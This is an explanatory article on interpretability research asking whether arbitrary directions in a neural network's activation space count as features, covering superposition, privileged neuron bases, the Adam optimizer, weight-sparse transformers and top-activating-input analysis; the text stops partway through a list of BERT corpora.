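# Can Any Direction in a Neural Network's Activation Space Be Read as a Feature?

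## What it means to call a direction a feature

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. Interpretability researchers study the intermediate lists to try to work out what a trained network has learned. Their basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel in a picture or the use of French in a text. Many of them treat a feature as a direction in the space where each list is a point. Since 2013 they have disagreed about whether all directions qualify, only those that line up with single neurons, or some other special set.

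### Activation vectors, neurons and projections

Given an input x, a layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers φ(x), called the activation vector. A vector of n numbers is a point in an n-dimensional space, called the activation space. The dimension n can be large. For example, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses vectors of 4,096 numbers from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta.

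The number at position i in the list is the activation of neuron i. A neuron "fires" when its activation is well away from zero. Geometrically, neuron i is an axis of the space, the direction e_i with a 1 in position i and a 0 everywhere else.

A direction, more generally, is any vector v of length one. The projection of φ(x) onto v is the inner product

⟨φ(x), v⟩ = φ₁(x)v₁ + φ₂(x)v₂ + … + φₙ(x)vₙ,

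which measures how far the activation vector extends along v. Set v equal to e_i and every term but one vanishes, leaving the activation of neuron i. Reading a neuron is therefore a special case of reading a direction. A layer has only n neuron axes, but (for n above one) infinitely many directions.

In the usual definition, a feature is a vector of length one (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). Its direction determines which feature it is, and the extent of the activation vector along that direction is the feature's strength. When several features are present, their contributions add up. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a representation linear. The features themselves can still be complicated functions of the input, because "linear" describes only the step from feature strengths to activation vector.

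Most current language models are transformers, whose layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. The neurons sit inside the layers, in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. A transformer neuron is therefore an axis in its own block and also writes along a direction in the residual stream, which need not line up with an axis there.

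### The same arithmetic, a feature or a mixture

Take a layer with only two neurons and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Suppose the network stores the property "the text is in French" along v. When the property has strength 5, the activation vector is 5v = (3, 4). Both neurons fire, but neither has an activation of 5. Projecting the activation vector onto v recovers the strength: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

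Now add a second property, "the text mentions a dog", along w = (0.8, −0.6), at a right angle to v. At strength 5 it produces (4, −3), so each neuron responds to both French and dogs. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated properties. The layer still loses no information. A French text about a dog, with both properties at strength 5, gives (7, 1), and projecting this onto v and onto w returns 5 each time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by rotating two neuron-aligned features through 45 degrees, after which both neurons respond to both features but no information is lost. So neurons can be polysemantic simply because the features don't line up with the neuron axes. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*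 lists off-axis features at right angles as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without it.

The same direction v is a mixture in a network with a different layout, where the first neuron responds to cats in photographs and the second to cars. A cat at strength 3 gives (3, 0) and a car at strength 3 gives (0, 3). Their projections onto v are 1.8 and 2.4, so v responds to both, and a projection of 2.4 could come from a car at strength 3 or a cat at strength 4. The vector (3, 4) can also occur in this network, when a photograph has a cat at strength 3 and a car at strength 4, and its projection onto v is again 5.

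The two cases differ in how the network arranges properties in the space. Neither v nor any single activation vector shows this arrangement, so telling the cases apart requires looking at many inputs or at what later layers do with the result.

Elhage and colleagues make the same distinction: cat and car are features, while cat + car and cat − car seem like mixtures. They concede that they have no definition that fully justifies this distinction, and they consider three. The first, that a feature is any function of the input, would count cat + car as a feature. The second, that a feature is any property people can understand, would exclude properties that a network discovers before people do. Their example is a chemical structure that AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein shapes, might detect. The third, which they had in mind when writing, is that a feature is a property to which a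 sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because whether something is a feature of one network depends on what a larger network, which may not exist, would do.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers on all sides of the dispute talk about interpretable directions, and they mean at least three things by it.

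In the weakest sense, a direction is a feature if people can describe the inputs that activate it. To find a description, someone collects the inputs with the largest projections onto the direction and looks for what they share. A mixture can pass this test by luck. In the cat-and-car network, a car scores higher on v than a cat of equal strength, so the top inputs may all be cars, and an observer would label v "cars" without noticing that it also responds to cats.

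In a stricter sense, calling a direction a feature means that it detects a property. Across the whole range of inputs, the projection onto it is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Checking this requires inputs labeled for the property. The mixture fails as a car detector by this standard, because strong cat inputs also produce a high projection.

The third meaning concerns the network itself. A direction is a feature in this sense if later layers use it, so that changing the activation vector along that direction changes the output in the expected way. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature with a good description in words need not be one that the network uses. (They grade such claims on a finer scale of six levels, which runs from statistical presence in the activations to an account that predicts the network's behavior in cases it was not fitted to.)

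A direction can also respond to unrelated inputs but have a single effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that takes part in recalling two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it adds the word "John" to the output in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

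A good description on its own is weak evidence that a network has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper argues that the common interpretability methods have the same weakness, since several of them, including tests of detection and even causal analyses, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A result about one direction therefore needs a baseline, such as the same measurement on random directions or on an untrained network.

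### Word vectors and the freedom to rotate

Word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model learns for each word, drew wide attention to the idea that meaning belongs to directions rather than to single coordinates. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained a small network on 320 million words of broadcast news and compared the vectors of related words. Pairs in the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. For example, the step from "apples" to "apple" nearly matched the step from "cars" to "car".

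That regularity gives a way to solve analogies. For "a is to b as c is to what?", compute

y = x_b − x_a + x_c

and look for the word whose vector points most nearly the same way as y. King − Man + Woman gives a vector very close to Queen. On a test of 8,000 grammatical analogies the best vectors answered almost 40 percent correctly, where guessing would get a small fraction of one percent. With a simpler and faster model, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, reached 55 percent on questions of meaning and 59 percent on questions of grammar in a different test. The search in that paper leaves out the words of the question. A correct answer therefore shows that Queen is the nearest of the remaining words, which is less than the famous equation suggests, since y may still lie closer to King.

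None of this depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating all the word vectors together changes every number in them but preserves lengths, angles and the match between offsets, so each analogy gets the same answer. Elhage and colleagues extend the argument to the whole network. Any reversible transformation of the word vectors can be undone in the weights that come next, which gives an identical model with different axes. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of a word vector to mean anything.

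A typical network applies a nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A rotation before this step generally cannot be undone after it, so the neuron axes have a special role in the computation. Researchers disagree about whether these axes are also more meaningful than other directions.

### Four claims about directions

1. Any direction is about as interpretable as a neuron. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, held this of image classifiers after they looked at the images that most excited single neurons and random directions and found shared properties in both. They cited the word-vector results as a similar and even stronger conclusion, and inferred that the space as a whole, more than its individual units, carries the meaning. "Interpretable" here has the first of its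 senses: people could see what the images had in common.

2. Neuron axes are more interpretable than random directions. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated the view of Szegedy and colleagues as the default hypothesis and set a rival against it, namely that training settles on a special set of axes. They measured detection of labelled concepts and found far fewer matches after a random rotation, although the rotated layer held exactly the same information. Some researchers now make a stronger case for neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and blames the polysemantic neurons of an early image model on its architecture and on weak tools. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues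 (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue along the same lines but classify a neuron primarily by its role in the computation, and only secondarily by how alike the texts that excite it are. Part of their case is that a model needs few of its neurons at a time. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token (a word or piece of a word) but a larger number of them. None of these figures settles the comparison with random directions, since a neuron can have one clear job whether or not other directions would score as well.

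3. Particular directions off the axes are features, and most other directions are mixtures. This is the position of Elhage and colleagues. It is compatible with the findings of Bau and colleagues: neuron axes may beat random directions while the right off-axis directions beat both. It does conflict with the view that any direction will do, at least if "interpretable" means more than describable. And it creates a practical problem, because someone has to find the right directions among infinitely many candidates.

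4. Some features need a plane, a curve or a region. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found days of the week arranged in a circle inside two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A projection onto one line gives pairs of different points on a circle the same reading, so no single direction captures the day. Their test for a truly multi-dimensional feature is that no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. They still place each circle in a flat plane and still add features up, so they amend the picture in Elhage and colleagues more than they reject it.

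Work from 2026 describes a wider range of shapes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* lists a helix for years but a straight line for temperature, and *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports stars and constellations laid out on a sphere. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) departs furthest from the single direction, dividing the activation space of two language models into as many as 32,000 regions, each with its own small set of local directions. If that picture is right, a direction may have one meaning in one region and a different meaning, or none, in another.

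## What theory predicts about random directions and neuron axes

A simple geometric model of activation vectors predicts that a random direction will pick up a little of every feature. In this model, neuron axes are like any other directions. Where they are special in a real network, the cause is the operations applied to each neuron separately, or the training method.

### The additive model and superposition

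The additive model puts the usual picture of features, as directions whose contributions add up, into a formula. Take a layer with n dimensions and N features, and let w_i be the direction of feature i and f_i its strength on a given input. The activation vector φ(x), or h for short, is then

h = Σ f_i w_i = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_N w_N.

Most strengths are zero on any one input, because most texts are not in French and do not mention a dog. Researchers call features of this kind sparse. Projecting h onto a direction v gives

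⟨h, v⟩ = Σ f_i ⟨w_i, v⟩,

so a reading along any direction is a weighted sum of the active features, and the weights are the overlaps ⟨w_i, v⟩. If v is itself a feature direction, say w₁, then that feature has weight 1. Shi and colleagues call the contribution of all the others cross-talk. (They also allow for a residual, the part of h that no feature on the list explains.)

A network with an n-dimensional activation space can place up to n feature directions at right angles to each other, with no cross-talk. In superposition, the number of features N is larger than n, so some directions have to overlap. The overlaps can still be small. Elhage and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of directions that fit in a space, all within a fixed small tolerance of right angles to each other, grows exponentially with the dimension.

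Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and the network stores them in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. If only the first feature is present, h is 1, and if only the second is present, h is −1. Decoding fails only when both are present, because h is then 0, as it is when both are absent. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this happens on a fraction p² of inputs, or one in 10,000 when p is 0.01. Decoding h this way requires a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

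Networks learn such codes in training. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. The researchers chose the features themselves, and they say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

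### One random direction, 10,000 features

Suppose a layer has 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest version of GPT-2, and stores 10,000 features in directions scattered evenly over the sphere. Each input activates 20 of these features, chosen at random, at strength 1. Let v be a randomly chosen direction.

The squared overlaps of v with any 768 perpendicular directions add up to 1, so its average squared overlap with any given direction is 1/768. A typical overlap is therefore 1/√768, or about 0.036, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The overlaps follow a nearly Gaussian distribution, and the largest of 10,000 Gaussian draws is usually a little under four standard deviations above the mean, so the best-matched of 10,000 features overlaps v by about 0.14 by chance.

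On any one input, the projection adds up 20 of these overlaps. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum grows only with the square root of their number, to √20 × 0.036 ≈ 0.16. The best-matched feature occurs on one input in 500, and when present it adds 0.14, slightly less than the typical shift from the other features. Even among inputs that project more than three standard deviations above the mean, only about 2 percent contain this feature, so labelling v after it would be wrong for nearly all of them. The other features match v less well, so none of them can be read from it either.

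Along a true feature direction, by contrast, the feature contributes 1 when present, and the other features add the same noise of about 0.16. Out of 10,000 inputs, about 20 contain the feature. Nearly all of these exceed a threshold of 0.6, while only about one of the remaining 9,980 does.

Spacing directions more carefully than chance would lowers the noise only slightly on average. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap among N directions in n dimensions, which implies a mean square of at least (N − n)/(n(N − 1)) per pair. With 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.035, and random placement already achieves 0.036. A network can, however, let features overlap if they seldom occur together, or make the overlaps negative so that a ReLU removes them. Training may well produce such arrangements, and the figure of 0.16 holds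 only for features that occur independently.

A projection is also only one way to read a feature. For a single linear readout to work on every combination of k active features, the layer's width has to grow almost as fast as k². Methods that solve for all the active features at once need a width that grows in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. So a feature can be recoverable from a layer even when no projection reads it cleanly.

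### Most projections look Gaussian

Under the additive model, the reading along v is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is close to Gaussian. The additive model is not necessary for this. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian under suitable conditions. For projections onto a line, the conditions are that nearly all the data vectors have about the same length and nearly all pairs of them are close to perpendicular. This result concerns a limit, and *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) adds versions for a fixed number of points in a fixed number of dimensions.

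The 768-dimensional layer meets both conditions. The squared length of an activation vector is 20, give or take 1, and the inner product of two activation vectors is typically about 0.7, so they are nearly perpendicular. Real activation vectors often share a large common component that keeps them from being nearly perpendicular, so we have to subtract the average vector before the theorem can apply.

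Almost any kind of high-dimensional data should therefore produce a bell-shaped histogram along a random direction, so the histogram gives no information about whether the layer stores features. This is why statisticians developed projection pursuit, the search for directions along which the data do not look Gaussian. Sparse features produce such directions. Along w₁, the readings for 499 inputs in 500 form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the remaining reading is near 1. A common measure of heavy tails is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian, about 5.5 for the readings along w₁, and about 3 for readings along a random direction.

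However, nobody will find w₁ by drawing directions at random, because the chance that a random direction overlaps at least one of the 10,000 features by more than 0.5 is below one in 10⁴⁵. Any practical method has to use the data to guide the search, as sparse autoencoders do.

A direction can have heavy tails without being a feature. When activation vectors differ widely in length, projections onto most directions follow a mixture of narrow and wide bell curves, which has heavy tails. The fair comparison is with random directions in the same activations, since a kurtosis of 5.5 is little evidence of a feature if random directions have the same kurtosis.

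The theorem also does not apply when a few directions hold most of the variance. Suppose that half the total variance of a 768-dimensional layer lies along one direction u, which separates computer code from ordinary prose. A random direction overlaps u by only about 0.036, but the variance along u is so large that this small overlap contributes as much variance to the readings as the other 767 dimensions combined. Readings along a typical random direction therefore have a correlation of about 0.7 or −0.7 with readings along u. Nearly every random direction looks like a weak detector of code or of prose, so an observer who inspected a hundred of them might report a hundred interpretable directions when there is only one. Removing u, or rescaling the activations so that every direction has equal variance, eliminates the effect.

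### Why the top inputs can still look alike

Szegedy and colleagues found shared properties in the top images of random directions, which looks puzzling given the arithmetic so far. In the layer with 10,000 independent features, even the best-matched feature would appear in only about one in thirty top inputs, so the ten highest of 100,000 inputs would have little in common.

Real inputs, however, do not combine independent features at random. Photographs of school buses are similar in color, shape and setting, and their activation vectors lie close together. Suppose the data form 100 clusters of 1,000 inputs each in the same 768 dimensions. Each cluster's center is at a distance of 10 from the origin in its own direction, and the cluster's members spread around that center with a standard deviation of 0.1 along every direction.

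The centers' projections onto a random direction v have a standard deviation of 10 × 0.036 = 0.36. The largest of the 100 projections is about 0.90 on average, and the second largest is about 0.77. In the leading cluster, the ten highest of the 1,000 members lie more than about 0.23 above their center, or above 1.13. To rank among them, a member of the next cluster has to lie 0.36 above its own center, which is 3.6 within-cluster standard deviations. Only about one input in 7,000 lies that far out, and the cluster has 1,000. The top ten therefore come almost entirely from the cluster whose center projects furthest, so if that cluster contains school buses, the observer sees almost only school buses.

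We learn almost nothing about v from this. The overlap between v and the direction of the bus cluster is only about 0.09, and any other random direction would also have put some cluster on top. v is a poor detector because no threshold separates the readings of the leading cluster (0.90 ± 0.1) from those of the next one (0.77 ± 0.1). The problem may not be visible in the histogram either, since ten inputs out of 100,000 hardly change its shape. Sometimes two cluster centers project almost equally far along a random direction, and its top ten inputs then mix two unrelated kinds. An observer would probably call such a direction polysemantic, although it differs from other random directions only by chance.

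*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence on how much of the clustering comes from the network's training. The researchers recorded the activations of one layer of an image classifier, grouped them into 256 clusters with a standard algorithm, and took the direction of each cluster. They used an automatic measure of visual similarity to score each direction by how alike its top five images were. The cluster directions scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons, and they did so again when the researchers repeated the analysis on untrained versions of the networks. Similar pictures produce similar activations even when the weights are random, so a direction's top images can look alike because of the dataset and the architecture, without any learning.

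### When neuron axes are special

In the additive model, a neuron axis is a direction like any other. Unless something in the network makes features tend to align with the axes, the calculation for a random direction also applies to a neuron. The neuron would then respond slightly to thousands of features without responding clearly to any of them.

Nothing pulls when the next step is linear, for the same reason that the axes of word vectors are arbitrary. Let g be the part of the network that comes after the layer, Q a rotation of the activation space and Qᵀ the reverse rotation. Then

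g(QᵀQφ(x)) = g(φ(x))

for every input x. A linear next step can absorb Qᵀ into its weights, so a network that stores Qφ(x) in this layer can give the same outputs as the original, although its neurons respond to quite different things. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) spells this out for a network of two linear layers, where a single neuron could represent any feature at all without a change in the function. Linear readings are just as indifferent, because ⟨Qφ(x), Qv⟩ = ⟨φ(x), v⟩. Whatever a projection or a linear probe can read before the rotation, another can read after it.

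Elementwise nonlinearities, which act on each neuron separately, break the rotational symmetry. For example, a ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Because the two results differ, the next layer's weights can no longer absorb the rotation.

The two-neuron network that stores French along (0.6, 0.8) and dogs along (0.8, −0.6) shows why features might move towards the axes. A dog at strength 5 gives the activation vector (4, −3). If the layer applies a ReLU, the vector becomes (4, 0), and the reading for dogs falls from 5 to 3.2. The reading for French rises from 0 to 2.4, even though the text contains no French. If each property had its own neuron, the ReLU would leave its strength unchanged. Elhage and colleagues use the term "privileged basis" for axes that the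 architecture singles out in this way. They stress that such a basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

Superposition makes features less likely to align with single neurons, since 10,000 features cannot each have one of 768 neurons. The network can still work when features share neurons, because the nonlinearity that distorts poorly mixed features also removes interference between them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both fire, a later neuron for cars can receive enough input to activate, while neurons for cats or dumbbells receive too little and stay inactive. "Car wheel" is therefore a feature of the network, although neither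 neuron represents it on its own.

The cleanest test of whether the nonlinearity pulls representations towards its special axes is to move those axes and see whether the representations follow. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) does this with purpose-built activation functions whose special axes can point away from the neurons. The experiments exclude other possible influences and identify the form of the activation function as a direct cause of the alignment. Representations therefore align with the axes of the nonlinearity, which in ordinary networks are the neuron axes.

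Comparisons between separately trained networks also suggest, less decisively, that neuron axes matter. If the axes were arbitrary, two networks might learn the same geometry, but their neurons would match no better than after a random rotation. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) measures how well the neurons of two networks pair up as one network is gradually rotated. The neurons matched better than chance across a range of architectures and training datasets. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* also concludes that the axes matter, but finds no unique set of axes that a network needs for a given accuracy. Training therefore favors some neuron-level solutions without settling on one. This partial preference would also fit the drop in concept matches that Bau and colleagues found after rotating a layer.

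### The residual stream and the Adam optimizer

By this argument, the axes of a transformer's MLP neurons are privileged because the neurons pass through an elementwise nonlinearity. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, and layers read from it and write to it through full weight matrices that can absorb any rotation, so its coordinates should be no more meaningful than random directions.

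Tim Dettmers showed, however, that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of Anthropic investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), using a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of its 1,280 residual coordinates had such outliers.

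For a test that needs no arbitrary cutoff, they turned to kurtosis, applied differently from before. They took a single activation vector and treated its 1,280 coordinates as the sample. If features point in random directions, these coordinates should look like draws from a Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher. After a random rotation of the same vectors the kurtosis was almost exactly 3, so the heavy tails belonged to the original axes. (A kurtosis of 3 would not have proved the opposite, as the three note, because features with Gaussian strengths could produce it too.)

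They then ruled out suspects:

- Layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each block reads it, depends slightly on the choice of axes. A model with a version that does not depend on them had tails at least as heavy.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might reward keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating all the weights of a trained model changed its loss (its prediction error) by a tiny amount, less than the difference between two training runs.
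- Training might still need the axes in some way. So they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These learned as well as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

In one of the rotated models, all layers shared the same rotation, and the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. When each layer had its own rotation, only faint traces of the heavy tails remained. Something in training therefore favored the coordinates of the weight matrices, most strongly when all layers used the same ones. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) used for most language models, though the researchers did not claim to have proved that it was the cause.

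Adam is a plausible cause because it treats each weight separately. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the update by the square root of that average. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore changes by the same amount, and only the sign of its gradient matters. For two weights with gradient (3, 4), Adam moves along (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which is the direction of the gradient. Plain gradient descent follows the gradient in both cases. Adam's path through the space of weights thus depends on the choice of coordinates.

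In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which has no preferred axes. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout with gradient descent, although gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call this conclusive, which is hard to dispute for a small transformer, since only the optimizer changed. It is less certain that Adam accounts for all the outliers in models thousands of times larger.

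*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) makes the mechanism more precise by studying models in which two weight matrices U and V matter only through the product UVᵀ. Multiplying both by a rotation Q doesn't change the product, because (UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UVᵀ. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, have a symmetry of this kind because a head's attention scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices. Singh trained pairs of transformers that computed the same function at the start but differed by such a rotation. Each pair stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56 percent. The pairs did not diverge under a variant of Adam with a single step size for all weights, which shows that Adam's separate treatment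 of each weight caused the divergence.

According to Singh, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor also break the symmetry, while Muon and Shampoo preserve it. If Adam is the only cause of preferred axes in the residual stream, a transformer trained entirely with Muon should not have them.

Adam's performance also depends on the axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam performs worse after a random rotation of the whole parameter space, and that the drop is smaller when the rotation stays within each layer. This is compatible with the Anthropic experiments, where rotations did not hurt performance, because those experiments rotated the activations passing between layers and left Adam working in the ordinary coordinates of each weight matrix.

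The kurtosis test shows that some residual coordinates are much larger than others, but it does not establish that these privileged axes line up with features. Caples and Neuhaus present some early evidence that they do and leave the question for future research. The outliers can also affect tests of random directions in a residual stream, because a coordinate 20 times larger than the rest can act as a dominant direction that makes every random direction look alike.

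### Training a network to have readable axes

If neuron axes are special because of the architecture and the training, then changing the training should make them easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only about one activation in four at the points where layers read, compute and write.

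Requiring sparse weights privileges the axes more thoroughly than a ReLU does. Rotating a sparse matrix fills it with small nonzero numbers, so a rotated copy of the network would violate the requirement. This applies to the coordinates of the residual stream as much as to the neurons. A neuron that can read from and write to only a few residual coordinates can also do little to spread a concept over many of them.

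To see whether the result was easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. At equal loss on the training data, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

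The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer writes to two residual coordinates. One is positive after an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first coordinate to find where the string began and copies the second to predict the matching mark. On this task, each coordinate is a single axis with a plain meaning, but over the whole training set, only some of the circuit's nodes had exactly one meaning.

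The same group's account of a bracket-counting circuit passed a harder test. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model misjudge the depth. Long lists caused this error both in the original model and in dense models of similar ability. But the researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day.

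*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the weights in dense models such as Pythia-70m.

None of this makes the neurons of an ordinary language model easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. For a given size, more sparsity made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. In preliminary work, they also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps that translate activations between the two, hoping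 to use the sparse network to explain the dense one.

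## Reading a direction from the inputs that excite it most

One of the most common ways to work out what a neuron or a direction responds to is still to look at its top inputs, the ones that excite it most. The dispute over random directions began with this method. If activation vectors form clusters, almost any direction's top inputs will resemble each other, whether or not the network stores a feature there.

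### The procedure

1. Choose a direction v. It can be a neuron axis e_i, a random direction or any other.
2. Run the network on a large set of inputs that it did not see in training, and compute the projection ⟨φ(x), v⟩ for each.
3. Sort the inputs by projection and keep the top few, usually about ten.
4. Look at them and name what they have in common.

The procedure needs no labels and works the same way for every direction, so it suits a comparison of neurons with random directions. (Dividing a vector of n independent Gaussian numbers by its length gives a random direction.) But the procedure uses very little of the data. With 50,000 images, the top ten are one image in 5,000, and the observer learns almost nothing about how the direction responds to the rest. Sorting in the opposite order gives the top inputs of −v, which may be unrelated to those of v.

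### Digits and photographs

Earlier studies had applied this procedure to single neurons, which assumes that neuron axes are special. Szegedy and colleagues also applied it to random directions. Their first network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and they ranked the images in the MNIST test set. (They call this network convolutional, although their list of MNIST networks includes only a fully connected network and one built on an autoencoder.) The second was AlexNet, which classifies photographs, and for it they ranked the images in the ImageNet validation set.

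For the digits, Szegedy and colleagues printed four rows of images for neurons and four for random directions, with about ten images and a caption in each row. One neuron's row consists of 0s, 5s and 6s, and the caption describes a lower round stroke. One random direction has a row of 2s and a caption about a lower left loop. The rows of photographs for AlexNet were similar. They concluded that neuron axes are no better than a random set of axes for inspecting what a layer represents.

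The paper's only evidence is these rows. It does not report how many directions gave a recognizable row, include ratings by people who did not know which rows came from neurons, or show rows of randomly chosen images for comparison. Chance alone would not explain the digit rows, since ten digits drawn at random seldom include more than three of a kind, and several of the rows are almost entirely 2s or 5s. A stricter comparison would be a random image together with the nine images nearest to it in activation space. Those images would probably share a stroke too, even though no direction was used to select them.

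The observer also has a lot of freedom in choosing a caption. The rows for two neurons and one random direction are almost entirely 2s. Their captions mention an upper round or lower straight stroke, a diagonal stroke and a lower left loop, but "the digit 2" would have fitted all three. Szegedy and colleagues add that this kind of analysis covers only a particular subset of inputs and does not explain how the layer behaves on other inputs.

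Four years later, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, reported a slightly different impression from GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. In their experience, random directions often seem interpretable, "but at a lower rate than basis directions". They give no rates, and they hand-picked the random directions in their figure for interpretability, so the figure shows that some random directions are interpretable but not how many.

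Most of their pictures come from a variant of the procedure that creates an input instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the projection. This helps to separate what excites a direction from what only appears alongside it in photographs. Without further constraints the process produces high-frequency noise, so researchers have to make the image look more natural. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, objected that researchers are already interpreting the network when they do this, before anyone looks at the picture. A single picture can also mislead. For one neuron, the synthetic image suggested the tops of dogs' heads. More varied images and real photographs suggested a fur-like texture, and one of the photographs showed a spoon.

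### A blind test on BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, supplied the count and the controls that were missing. BERT is a language model from 2018, very small by current standards. They took one activation vector of 768 numbers per sentence, from the final layer, at the marker that opens each input. The sentences came from four corpora:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
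- 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 sentences from a random sample of Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

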